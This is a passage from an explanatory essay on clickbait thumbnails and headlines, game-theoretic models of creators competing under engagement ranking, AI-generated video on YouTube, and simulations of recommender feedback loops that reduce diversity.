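Many of the misleading thumbnails in the sample are probably crude. Naveed and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, to identify them. The model was right 89% of the time when it had subtitles and a description of the video. With only the thumbnail, it was right 88% of the time, excluding the cases it refused to judge, so the misleading thumbnails almost certainly looked different from the honest ones. Many showed celebrities in jail or people merged with animals. A plausible picture of something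 that never happens in the video would be harder to spot, both for the model and for researchers searching by hand.

### How the definition changes the count

*YTClickbait21K* (Islam, Jubaer and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample and a looser definition. It covered 21,238 videos from 40 channels chosen for their popularity and variety. Three annotators labelled each video, and the majority decided. They considered the title, the thumbnail, whether these matched the content, the video's engagement and the channel's history, and whether the video was presented honestly overall. They were supposed to label an ambiguous video as clickbait if it was suspicious on several counts. In total, 9,653 videos (45%) were labelled clickbait.

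This figure depends heavily on which channels the researchers chose. The entertainment channels MrBeast and BRIGHT SIDE had a higher proportion of attention-grabbing titles than BBC News and Reuters. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of videos on entertainment channels and 10% of videos on news channels are clickbait, and that every channel supplies the same number of videos. Clickbait would then make up 45% of a sample from 20 channels of each kind, but 27.5% of a sample from 10 entertainment channels and 30 news channels.

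The definition matters as much as the choice of channels. Under the first criterion, a title counts against a video if it withholds key information to make people curious. "I tried the world's strangest diet" would count against a video even if the video shows the diet in full. Naveed and colleagues looked for a mismatch between thumbnail and video, so they would have no reason to call such a video misleading. They left out titles because few in their sample were deceptive. They also cite an earlier study of 87 videos considered free of clickbait. Nine had titles that looked like clickbait, but none of the nine turned out to be misleading.

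People also disagree when they use the same definition. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Islam and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.65. With 45% of videos labelled clickbait, that means two annotators disagreed on roughly one video in six on average. The annotators still rated their certainty at an average of 4.79 out of 5.

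Naveed and colleagues report a kappa of 0.96, perhaps because they sought out clear cases. One of their two annotators was the researcher who picked the videos.

Automatic detectors have similar trouble. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks* (2021) compared several detectors on headlines that people had shared online, and the detectors agreed on a classification only 47% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse when Naveed and colleagues tested it on another team's collection of 197 videos. Its F1 score was 0.72, on a measure that reflects both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

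The share of clickbait in published collections therefore varies widely. In those Islam and colleagues list, it ranges from 12% of 38,517 Twitter posts to 63% of about 13,600 YouTube videos. The researchers who collected the YouTube videos labeled them by channel, so every video from a "clickbait channel" counted as clickbait. These collections are meant for training detectors, and a balanced mixture works well for that, but it is no use for estimating how common clickbait is.

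The labels in *YTClickbait21K* are also poorly suited to testing whether clickbait gets more views. The annotators could see each video's view count and were told to consider engagement. If they were more likely to label a video as clickbait when it seemed suspiciously popular, the data would show a link between clickbait and views even if none existed.

### What a platform-wide figure would take

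Estimating how much clickbait viewers see requires labeling a random sample of impressions. A sample of uploads wouldn't account for how often YouTube shows each video. If 1% of videos had misleading thumbnails but YouTube showed them ten times as often as other videos, they would make up about 9% of impressions. Only YouTube can draw a random sample of all its impressions, because outsiders don't know which thumbnails it showed to whom.

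Labelling would be affordable. Naveed and colleagues put the cost of checking a video with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about four cents, so 10,000 videos would cost roughly $420. The harder problem is false alarms, which matter more when misleading thumbnails are rare. Suppose the true share is 5%, and that a detector catches 94% of misleading thumbnails but also flags 7% of honest ones, which is close to the model's best performance on the balanced sample. It would flag

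0.94 × 5% + 0.07 × 95% ≈ 11.4%

of the thumbnails, more than twice the true share, and most of the ones it flagged would be honest. If the error rates are known, it is easy to correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Correcting for the detector's errors gives (11.4 − 7) ÷ (94 − 7), or about 5%. But the error rates have to be measured on thumbnails like the ones being studied. If the detector flagged 10% of ordinary honest thumbnails instead of 7%, using the old rate would give an estimate of about 8% when the true share was still about 5%. People would therefore have to check a random subset by watching the videos, and the result would still depend on whether they counted exaggeration as misleading.

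### The Upworthy headline experiments

Neither collection shows how many extra clicks a misleading thumbnail produces. To measure that, researchers would need to show people different thumbnails for the same video. The closest large experiments with public data used headlines. Upworthy, an American website famous for headlines that held back the point of the story, routinely tested several combinations of headline and picture for its articles. It randomly assigned visitors to versions and recorded who clicked. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which contains 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015.

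*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used 22,743 of these experiments to study headline wording. In relative terms, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%. About 1.5% of impressions led to a click, so an extra negative word produced roughly one more click for every 2,800 impressions. That effect is small for one article but matters to a site with hundreds of millions of impressions.

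This is evidence about sensational wording more than about deception, since a gloomy headline can be accurate. It probably also understates the effect of turning a plain headline into clickbait, because Upworthy wrote nearly all its headlines to attract clicks and was mostly comparing one clickbait headline with another. The experiments recorded clicks, so they can't show whether people read the article or came back to the site.

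The archive's maintainers later found that random assignment had failed in some of the experiments, and they advised researchers to exclude those. If one headline went mainly to people who had come from Facebook and another to people who had come from a newsletter, a difference in clicks might be due to the readers. If the failures had nothing to do with the wording, their effects should largely cancel out over thousands of tests. But Robertson and colleagues calculated the 2.3% before the problem was known, so it needs to be checked using only the sound experiments.

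Other research on headlines gives even less reason to expect large effects. In two of the studies in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks*, clickbait headlines made people no more curious than ordinary ones did. For video, Naveed and colleagues cite a claim that misleading thumbnails raise click-through rates by 14%, without explaining how it was measured. If the figure is right, a misleading thumbnail would lose its advantage in YouTube's test if it also cut average viewing time per click by more than about 12%.

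No public experiment seems to have randomly assigned viewers misleading or honest thumbnails for the same videos and reported how long they watched. Creators may have run many such comparisons with YouTube's tool, but the results aren't public. The effect on trust would be harder to measure, because an experimenter would have to show each group of viewers one kind of thumbnail for months, then count how often each group clicked on the channel's later videos.

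## A model of creators who choose between quality and clickbait

A creator can test thumbnails to find out what works for one video, but whether the video gets recommended also depends on what other creators make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this competition as a game in which creators choose how much effort to put into a video and how much clickbait to add. Some of the results are what critics of engagement ranking would expect, and others are odd enough that it helps to see how they arise.

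### The rules of the game

Each creator makes one video and chooses its quality, *q*, and its amount of gaming, *g*. Gaming, or bait, means anything that raises engagement while making the video worse for the viewer, such as a misleading thumbnail or needless outrage. Quality also raises engagement, but raising it with bait takes less effort.

A viewer's utility rises with quality and falls with bait. Doing something else gives the viewer a utility of zero, so they refuse any video that would give them less. The platform scores the videos and shows the viewer the highest-scoring one they would accept. That video's creator earns 1, and every creator pays production costs whether or not anyone watches.

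Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing their own video while the others kept theirs. Creators have to randomise in equilibrium, because a rival who knew exactly what they were making could narrowly beat it.

### An illustration with two creators

Take two creators and one type of viewer, with these invented formulas:

engagement = *q* + *g*

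viewer's utility = 1 + *q* − *g*

creator's cost = *q*

Bait is free here, and an honest video that took no effort is worth 1 to the viewer.

If the platform ranks by engagement, each creator adds bait until the viewer is only just willing to accept the video, which happens at *g* = 1 + *q* and leaves the viewer with a utility of 0. Engagement is then 2*q* + 1, so the creator with the higher quality wins.

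Suppose one creator picks a quality at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the other invests 0.3, they win 30% of the time, so their expected winnings equal their investment and they break even. The same is true of any other investment up to 1, and investing more than 1 loses money. So when both creators pick at random in this way, neither can do better by switching to another strategy. The higher of their two qualities averages 2/3.

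If the platform ranks by quality instead, the creators compete over quality in the same way, but bait no longer helps. Assuming they then leave it out, the viewer's utility averages 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67. If the platform recommends at random, each creator gets half the audience whatever they make, so neither invests anything and the viewer's utility is 1.

| Platform ranks by | Average quality | Average bait | Average engagement | Viewer's utility |
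|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Creators make videos of the same quality under engagement ranking as under quality ranking, but under engagement ranking they add enough clickbait to cancel the viewer's whole benefit from that quality.

### Why good videos carry more bait

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when viewers are all of one type and bait costs something, videos with more bait are at least as good as videos with less. This is because a creator who adds bait to a video that viewers barely accept must also improve the video, or viewers will refuse it. For example, viewers may accept a silly thumbnail on a well-researched documentary but reject a poorly researched one with the same thumbnail.

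They looked for this pattern in an existing survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about the top ten tweets in each of two feeds, one personalised and one chronological. They measured bait by how angry a tweet's author seemed to the reader, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they always rose together, was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Among non-political tweets, it was 0.05 in the personalised feed and practically zero in the chronological one.

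These correlations are weak, and likes are a poor measure of quality. Likes are a form of engagement, which bait is assumed to raise in the game, so angry tweets could collect more likes without being any better. Immorlica and colleagues also mention that likes rose with many of the other emotions in the survey, including pleasant ones, which suggests that emotional tweets get more likes in general. The test result is compatible with their theory, but it would probably have been much the same if the theory were false.

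### Making bait more expensive

If the model has only one type of viewer, the average quality of what people watch goes down when clickbait gets harder to produce.

In the illustration, suppose a unit of bait costs half as much as a unit of quality. Bait is still the cheaper way to raise engagement, so creators spend on it first. They add quality only when viewers would otherwise refuse more bait, and by then they have less left to spend. Half of the videos now have no quality, and the highest possible quality is 1/3. The average quality of the video the viewer sees falls from 0.67 to 0.14.

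Immorlica and colleagues conclude from this that publishing a ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, might improve quality, because it saves creators from working out how to game the formula and so makes clickbait easier to make.

But viewers wouldn't necessarily be better off. In the illustration, the viewer's average utility is about 0.08 when bait takes half as much effort as quality, compared with 0 when bait takes no effort. When bait takes effort, some creators use less of it than viewers would put up with, which slightly more than makes up for the lower quality of the videos. Publishing the formula would raise quality in this example but leave viewers slightly worse off, because bait would increase even more.

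### Worse than random, and less engaging

In the illustration, viewers are worse off under engagement ranking than under random recommendation. With one type of viewer, this always happens if viewers would rather watch a video made with no effort and no clickbait than do something else. If they wouldn't, creators under random recommendation invest only enough to make viewers accept the video, and viewers gain nothing under either system. I doubt many people would enjoy a random selection of YouTube videos made with no effort, so I wouldn't treat the comparison as a forecast. When viewers differ, either system can be better for them. In a version of the game about watch time, Immorlica and colleagues found cases where engagement ranking beat random recommendation with two types of viewer, but only when the two types were fairly similar.

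Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can't happen with one type of viewer, but it can when viewers fall into ten groups with very different tolerance for bait. A video with enough bait to attract the tolerant groups drives the others away, so each creator has to aim at one group. Each group is only about a tenth of the audience, so creators have little reason to put much effort into quality. In Immorlica and colleagues' example with ten groups, the average quality people watch is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking, where a good video without bait suits everyone. If most groups tolerate little bait, the bait can't make up for the lost quality, and total engagement is lower than under quality ranking.

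They prove that such cases exist but don't show that they are common. Still, a platform in this position would have trouble noticing, because engagement ranking gets the most engagement out of any fixed set of videos and would therefore win an ordinary test.

### Viewers who watch more than they want to

Viewers in this game know what is good for them, an assumption that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their example is a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it. A host who judges only by how much people eat will refill it anyway, which would be the right decision if the bowl held salad.

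They give each viewer an impulsive self and a considered self. After each video there is a probability *m* that the impulsive self is hooked, in which case the next video plays and the viewer doesn't think about it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this probability moreishness. Otherwise the considered self decides. It has a probability *s* after each video of still wanting more, and once it has had enough it gets nothing from the rest. Each video it wants is worth *v* on average, and every video costs *W*, the value of whatever else the viewer could be doing. This gives:

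expected videos watched = 1/(1 − *s*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *s*) − *W* × *m*/(1 − *m*)

The first term in each line covers the videos the viewer wanted. The second covers the ones they watched after they'd had enough. Here is an example with invented values, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1:

| | *s* | *m* | Videos watched | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
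| Videos that hold real interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish videos | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, the viewer watches six videos instead of five, but they are better off in one and much worse off in the other. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length. In the last row, opening the app would leave the viewer worse off on balance, so they stop opening it. If a platform kept making its videos more moreish, engagement would climb steadily until the viewer suddenly quit.

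The platform in the model wants its viewers to be happy, but all of this still happens because it mistakenly treats watching as proof of enjoyment.

Removing moreishness altogether would also be a mistake, because gripping videos are often more enjoyable. If *v* in the example rose by 0.8 × *m*, the viewer would be best off at *m* = 0.5, but engagement would peak at about *m* = 0.86, where utility is back to zero.

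The abrupt exit depends on viewers correctly predicting how an evening on the app will go. Someone who always believes they will watch only five videos would keep coming back long after the app had stopped being worthwhile, so the platform would see no drop in use to warn it of the problem.

Immorlica and colleagues use these formulas in one version of their game, where creators need less effort to add moreishness than to hold real interest. This extends the theory to short-video feeds, which have no thumbnails to mislead viewers.

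### When creators make the same thing

Besides copying each other's clickbait, creators might converge on one subject or style, which would homogenise what they make. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) worked out when this should happen in a game where the platform shows each viewer the best match and higher quality takes more resources to produce.

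Suppose one viewer cares only about comedy and another only about drama. A creator can make a pure comedy, a pure drama, or a mixture of the two. Doubling a video's quality multiplies its cost by 2 to the power β, so β measures how steeply costs rise. In the basic version of the model, a pure comedy or pure drama of quality 1 costs 1. A comedy-drama that is as funny as that comedy and as dramatic as that drama costs 1.41 if β is 1. That is 0.71 per viewer, which is cheaper than specialising. If β is 2, the mixture costs 1 per viewer, the same as specialising. If β is 3, it costs 1.41 per viewer, so specialising is cheaper.

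The threshold in this case is exactly 2. Below it, creators can all settle on the same mixture, and above it they have to differ. For two equally large groups of viewers, the general formula is

threshold = 2 ÷ (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the groups' tastes when we draw them as arrows. Tastes with nothing in common are at 90 degrees, which gives 2. At 60 degrees the threshold is 4, because it is easier to please both groups at once.

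The number of creators doesn't appear in the formula, so a platform with a million creators need not offer more kinds of video than one with a hundred if costs and tastes favour the same mixture. But creators can make a profit when their videos differ, whereas competition eliminates that profit when they all make the same kind. Personalised ranking therefore doesn't necessarily push creators towards sameness.

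Jagadeesan and colleagues used real film ratings to estimate how far tastes differ but did not observe any creators. Nobody knows what β is for YouTube videos, and it surely differs between a gaming stream and a nature documentary.

### Where the creator game departs from YouTube

Immorlica and colleagues assume that viewers can see how much bait a video contains before they watch it. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it is a big one for thumbnails, because a misleading thumbnail works only if viewers can't tell that it is misleading. If viewers couldn't detect bait in advance, a creator could add it without having to improve the video. Under a ranking by clicks, creators could then use bait in place of quality and would have no reason to make better videos. The finding that better videos contain more bait would no longer hold.

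For their YouTube example, which is about clicks, Immorlica and colleagues say instead that a viewer quits the platform if their utility falls below zero. In the game, the creator who drove the viewer away earns nothing. The penalty for clickbait is weaker on a real platform, because that creator has already received the click and most of the loss falls on other creators whose videos the viewer would have watched later.

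The game leaves out reputation, which discourages clickbait. Each creator makes one video for one viewer, who never has to decide whether to trust the channel again. Suppose clickbait brings a creator 100 extra clicks today but reduces clicks on each of the next ten videos by 50. The game would include only the 100 extra clicks, but a creator who plans to keep the channel would lose 400 clicks overall.

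How much viewers punish a channel for clickbait is an open question. *TubeCensus* (2026) points out that outside researchers had no large, transparent record of YouTube channels and their audiences over time, so they couldn't study whether "rage bait" builds a lasting business or viewers eventually tire of it. The project has now built one from pages saved by the Internet Archive, covering channels and their subscriber counts over two decades. Subscriber counts don't show which channels used misleading thumbnails, but researchers could combine the counts with labelled videos.

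The choice between ranking by engagement and ranking by quality is also too stark, because YouTube already adjusts its ranking with viewer surveys. This is close to what Immorlica and colleagues recommend, which is to collect occasional feedback about quality.

Other models of creators have similar gaps. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) lists among its limitations that it treats quality as directly observable, that the creators in its model don't learn over time, and that nobody has checked the model against platform data. These game-theoretic models can show what incentives could do, but they can't measure how large any effect is on YouTube.

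### Mass production

The assumption that each creator makes one video also doesn't fit some channels. The reply girls of 2012 were already posting up to fifteen videos a day each, and AI has made it much faster to produce videos in large numbers. *After One-Click Video* (2026), written by people who make such videos, reports that a five-minute science explainer built on motion graphics used to take them five days. With an AI model writing the code that draws each frame, they now make three to five a day, which is 15 to 25 times as fast, and they still check each one themselves.

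Speed matters because a creator can post many variations and see which one the recommender promotes. Suppose each video has a 1% chance of finding a large audience. A creator who makes 300 videos has a 95% chance of at least one success. That would take four years if each video took five days to make, but only two months at a rate of five a day.

In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, cutting all costs by the same proportion doesn't change the threshold, which depends on how steeply costs rise with quality. Cheaper production therefore doesn't have to make videos more alike. Whether it helps viewers can depend on how videos are ranked. If AI halved the cost of quality in the two-creator illustration, average quality under engagement ranking would double to 1.33, but clickbait would also rise and the viewer's utility would stay at zero. Under quality ranking, the viewer's utility would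 rise from 1.67 to 2.33.

Platforms reward volume in several ways. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about low-quality AI content, or "AI slop", notes that the big platforms fund it through payments to creators while building their own AI video tools. Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026) describes an invitation-only test in six countries that pays creators a monthly bonus for uploading Shorts regularly, and more if they get views. In December 2025, Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* suggested that the ranking had also begun to push creators to post more often, though YouTube had not announced such a change. *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reports that creators fear a new way of counting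 views will add to the problem, though this is a fear rather than a measured effect.

### How much AI video there is

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimate that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026. More than half of the lower estimate comes from one service, Grok Imagine. For comparison, Huxiu's *YouTube的AI生死局* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, cites an estimate of 29 billion videos on all of YouTube. The AI video estimate includes clips that people generate and then throw away, so it doesn't show how many end up on YouTube.

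Most of the evidence on what viewers see comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) were AI-generated. YouTube called the report isolated and unverified, and said the platform shows new users a varied mix to find out what they like. Forbes then watched 200 Shorts on a long-established account and found that 17.5% were AI-generated. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that Kapwing found 59% in the same test on a new TikTok account.

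Each of these tests used one account, and the counters had to judge by eye which videos were AI-generated. The tests also don't show how ranking affected the results. A feed with 21% AI-generated videos would mean that the recommender was promoting them if they made up 10% of new Shorts, but demoting them if they made up 40%. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google knows whether the algorithm or the number of uploads is responsible.

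Kapwing also looked at the top 100 channels in each country. The Guardian's *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* reports that 278 of 15,000 channels, or under 2%, posted nothing but AI slop. Together they had 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year, an average of about $420,000 each. The income figures are rough because they come from multiplying views by a typical advertising rate, without data on whether a channel earns anything.

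The most-viewed of these channels, Bandar Apna Dost, had 2.07 billion views from over 500 videos, mostly of a realistic monkey in human situations. Many were variations on the same set-up. A South Korean channel, Three Minutes Wisdom, had almost as many views from 140 videos, which typically showed cute pets defeating wild animals.

So at least some creators can reach an enormous audience by repeatedly making nearly the same video. But these counts don't show whether YouTube's creators as a whole are becoming more alike, because they don't measure how similar videos are to one another or how that has changed. A researcher could compare the similarity of new videos before and after a change in the ranking, preferably alongside creators whom the change didn't affect. AI slop also differs from clickbait, since a video of a monkey cooking dinner may deliver what its opening promises.

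### YouTube's change in favour of original Shorts

YouTube has tried to discourage both repetition and copying. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) quotes its announcement that from 15 July 2025 it would update its guidelines to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content". In October 2026 it said it would favour original videos when ranking Shorts and reduce the reach of clips that people re-upload from other creators "without adding anything of your own" (Hutchinson, *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, 2026). Channels that mostly re-upload such clips will probably lose some of their audience. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) reports that Meta and X had recently made similar changes.

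The two-creator example shows how re-uploads might lower video quality. Suppose a third person copies the winning video and takes half its audience. Winning is then worth 0.5 instead of 1, so neither creator will invest more than 0.5, and the average quality of the winning video falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Reducing the reach of copies should restore some of the incentive to make good videos.

However, the change covers only a narrow kind of copying. Oberoi (2026), in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*, notes that people can still reuse clips if they add real commentary or editing, and that creators who cut up their own long videos will probably be unaffected. A video that imitates a successful format with newly generated footage isn't a re-upload, so it would presumably count as original under this rule, although it might still violate the 2025 guidelines on repetitious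 content.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change works. Rijo (2026) reports in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips* that YouTube gave no start date and no screen where creators can check whether it has demoted them, so researchers comparing Shorts before and after the change wouldn't know when it began.

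## Computer simulations of the recommendation loop

Game-theoretic models predict where creators' choices settle, but not how a feed changes from week to week as the platform retrains on its own results. To study those changes, researchers simulate viewers interacting with a working recommender over many rounds and record what the viewers consume. They can then rerun the simulation with the same viewers and a different recommender, or none, which is impossible with real people.

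### A loop with two topics

Suppose a viewer likes chess and cookery equally, but happened to spend 55% of last week's viewing on chess. The recommender fills this week's feed in proportion to the square of each topic's share of last week's viewing. If *p* is the share that went to chess, then

chess share of the feed = *p*² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

For *p* = 0.55 this gives 0.3025 ÷ 0.505, or 0.60. If the viewer watches whatever the feed offers, chess takes up 0.60 of this week's viewing, then 0.69, 0.83, 0.96 and over 0.99 in the following weeks. The viewer still likes both topics equally. If the first week had happened to favour cookery, the feed would have filled with cookery instead.

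Now suppose the viewer chooses some videos independently and splits those evenly between the topics. If *a* is the fraction of viewing that follows the recommendations, then

next week's chess share = *a* × (chess share of the feed) + (1 − *a*) × 0.5

| Viewing that follows recommendations | Where the chess share settles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 50% or less | 50% |

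Squaring the shares roughly doubles a small imbalance, as when 5 points above an even split became 10. If more than half of viewing is independent of the recommender, that viewing offsets more than the recommender adds, and the share drifts back to 50%. A recommender that cubed the shares would triple a small imbalance, so more than two-thirds of viewing would have to be independent for the share to return to 50%. One that matched last week's shares would leave a 55% share unchanged even if the viewer followed every recommendation. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly the recommender exploits its data and how much viewers rely on its recommendations.

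In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) prove a comparable result about opinions. Their model rewards a platform for recommending what users already agree with. One penalty applies when opinions become extreme or move away from where they would otherwise settle, and another applies when the platform pushes recommendations hard. If the reward and the two penalties each have a single weight, opinions are sure to stay stable when the square of the reward's weight is less than four times the product of the penalties' weights. A platform that doubled the reward's weight might therefore have to quadruple the weight of one penalty. If the platform rewards engagement too heavily, opinions can grow more extreme without limit.

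### Similar behaviour without more enjoyment

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes an influential early simulation. It had 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in each of 100 rounds. Each user consumed one item per round and never repeated an item.

Users chose by weighing how much they expected to enjoy an item against its place in the list. They could foresee 98% of their enjoyment on average, but an item in tenth place still had to look about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

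Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders, each based on one of the following: overall popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or patterns in all users' past behaviour. They also ran a random recommender and an "ideal" one that had access to each user's true tastes. In one version, they trained each system once, halfway through the simulation. In the other, they retrained it every round after the tenth, so its data increasingly reflected its own recommendations.

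They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items two people have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two users have consumed ten items each and have four in common, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often enjoy the same things. To account for this, they paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, and compared the pair's overlap with what it would have been under ideal recommendations.

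After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it rose above the ideal level under all four ordinary recommenders and kept rising, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours' also tended to lose the most compared with ideal recommendations. Users' tastes did not change, so only their consumption converged.

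The result held when Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, and in that comparison recommending by popularity made users most alike. But similarity between users did not reliably indicate how much consumption concentrated on hits. Recommenders based on past behaviour made users about as similar as those based on item attributes did, but they made consumption more unequal across items.

*T-RECS* (2021), which describes a toolkit for building such simulations, reports a replication with 400 runs for each recommender and broadly similar results. However, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Simulation as Experiment* that they misread one detail of the original method and paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's current estimate of those tastes. This changed only one line out of hundreds in the program, but two of the ordinary recommenders then made users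 *less* alike than the ideal one did.

Both results make sense. An imperfect recommender gives different items to some people who share tastes, so their items overlap less than they ideally would. It also gives the same items to people it wrongly considers similar, so their items overlap more. Whether recommenders make people more alike in a simulation can therefore depend on which people we compare.

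Two of the assumptions also matter for video. In the simulation, a user's enjoyment of an item does not depend on what they have already consumed, so a tenth chess video in a row is as good as the first. Chaney and colleagues expect that the harm would be larger if variety had value of its own. Simulated users also never overestimate how much they will enjoy an item, though they may underestimate it, so the simulation excludes clickbait.

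### When tastes change too

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied how recommendation loops can change viewers' tastes. They call a loop degenerate if a user's interest in something moves arbitrarily far from where it began, towards obsession or aversion.

Take an item for which each click raises the user's interest by a small step and each refusal lowers it by the same amount. In their simulation, the chance of a click is

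P(click) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−interest))

At an interest of 0, the chance of a click is 50%, so interest has no tendency to rise or fall. At an interest of 1, the chance is 73%. If it stayed there, interest would rise about 73 times and fall about 27 times over 100 showings, but the imbalance would be larger because the chance of a click grows as interest rises. Random variation alone will eventually push a neutral user to one side, which makes further movement in that direction more likely.

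Jiang and colleagues prove that interest degenerates under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item forever. But those conditions are assumptions about people. In a simpler version of their model,

next interest = (1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*

If *k* is 0.1, the gap between interest and its balance point grows by a tenth each time. If *k* is −0.1, perhaps because the viewer gets bored, the gap shrinks by a tenth each time and interest settles. Nobody has measured *k* for YouTube viewers, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest can't be observed directly.

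They then simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100. Under every recommender except a random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. A system that knew the user's interests exactly caused faster degeneration than two that had to learn them, because it kept serving the current favourites from the start.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items of uncertain appeal to learn about them. With a fixed pool of items, exploration at most slows the process. Adding a little random noise to the fully informed recommender sped the process up, because the noise uncovered items that were especially self-reinforcing, but larger amounts slowed it down.

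Jiang and colleagues needed both continuous exploration and a growing pool of items to stop degeneration, so that the system never had to keep showing the same items. An algorithm that always tried unseen items first needed only a slowly growing pool. Another, which explored less, needed a steady supply of new items, five per round in the simulation. The fully informed recommenders degenerated even with that supply because they didn't explore.

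YouTube may not meet the second condition even though it gains new videos constantly, because Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category. If people become attached to chess rather than to one particular chess video, another thousand chess videos add no new items, and new subjects appear much more slowly than new videos.

### Amazon shoppers and Last.fm listeners

Later simulations start from real consumption records. A 2025 Amazon simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues showed the "diversity paradox", in which recommenders make individuals' consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied. The gain in individual diversity came from medium and heavy buyers, while the lightest tenth of buyers hardly changed. In 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues reconsidered the paradox by following consumption month by month.

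The 2026 simulation uses records of Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 and of listening on the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. After dropping infrequent users, the team had 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items on Amazon, and 366 listeners and 9,254 artists on Last.fm. The Amazon "items" appear to be types of product, such as coffee, so people often buy the same one again.

The team used six months of records to set up the recommenders and then simulated two years. On each simulated day, users consumed as many items as they actually had that day, but the program determined which ones. The adoption rate is the chance that a given choice comes from the recommender's list of 20 items. The team tested rates of 0, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, and retrained the recommender every month on the resulting choices.

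When users don't follow a recommendation, they choose from a separate set of items:

- 40% are items popular with everyone that month.
- 40% are the user's own past favourites.
- 20% are random items the user has never tried.

A formula calculates the chance of selection for each item in this set from its popularity, a bonus for rare items and some random noise. Popularity has more weight for users whose past consumption is concentrated on a few items. The team also used the records to estimate how adventurous each user was.

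The study compared eight recommendation algorithms. Six rely only on records of who consumed what, for example by recommending items that often appear together in people's histories. The other two also use information about the users and items, such as age, country and product category.

The team measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread equally over the items consumed and approaches 1 as it concentrates on a few. A higher Gini means less diversity. Someone who plays five artists four times each has a Gini of 0. If they play one artist 16 times and the other four once each, it is 0.6. The individual figure is the average of all users' own Ginis, and the collective figure is the Gini of their combined consumption.

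At the end of the two years, listeners with higher adoption rates had more varied consumption under all eight algorithms. The differences among shoppers were small, and under some algorithms consumption was slightly less varied at intermediate adoption rates than at zero.

Collective diversity depended more on the data and the algorithm. On Amazon it generally fell as adoption rose. Under the SpectralCF algorithm, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Raising SpectralCF's adoption from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Overlap between shoppers more than doubled under three of the eight algorithms. On Last.fm the changes were mild, and overlap rose by at most 15%. An algorithm that recommends items similar to past choices made listening there more varied both individually and collectively,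 so the paradox did not occur.

Individual diversity sometimes rose without people discovering much that was new. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm listeners mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

### How individual diversity can rise and fall

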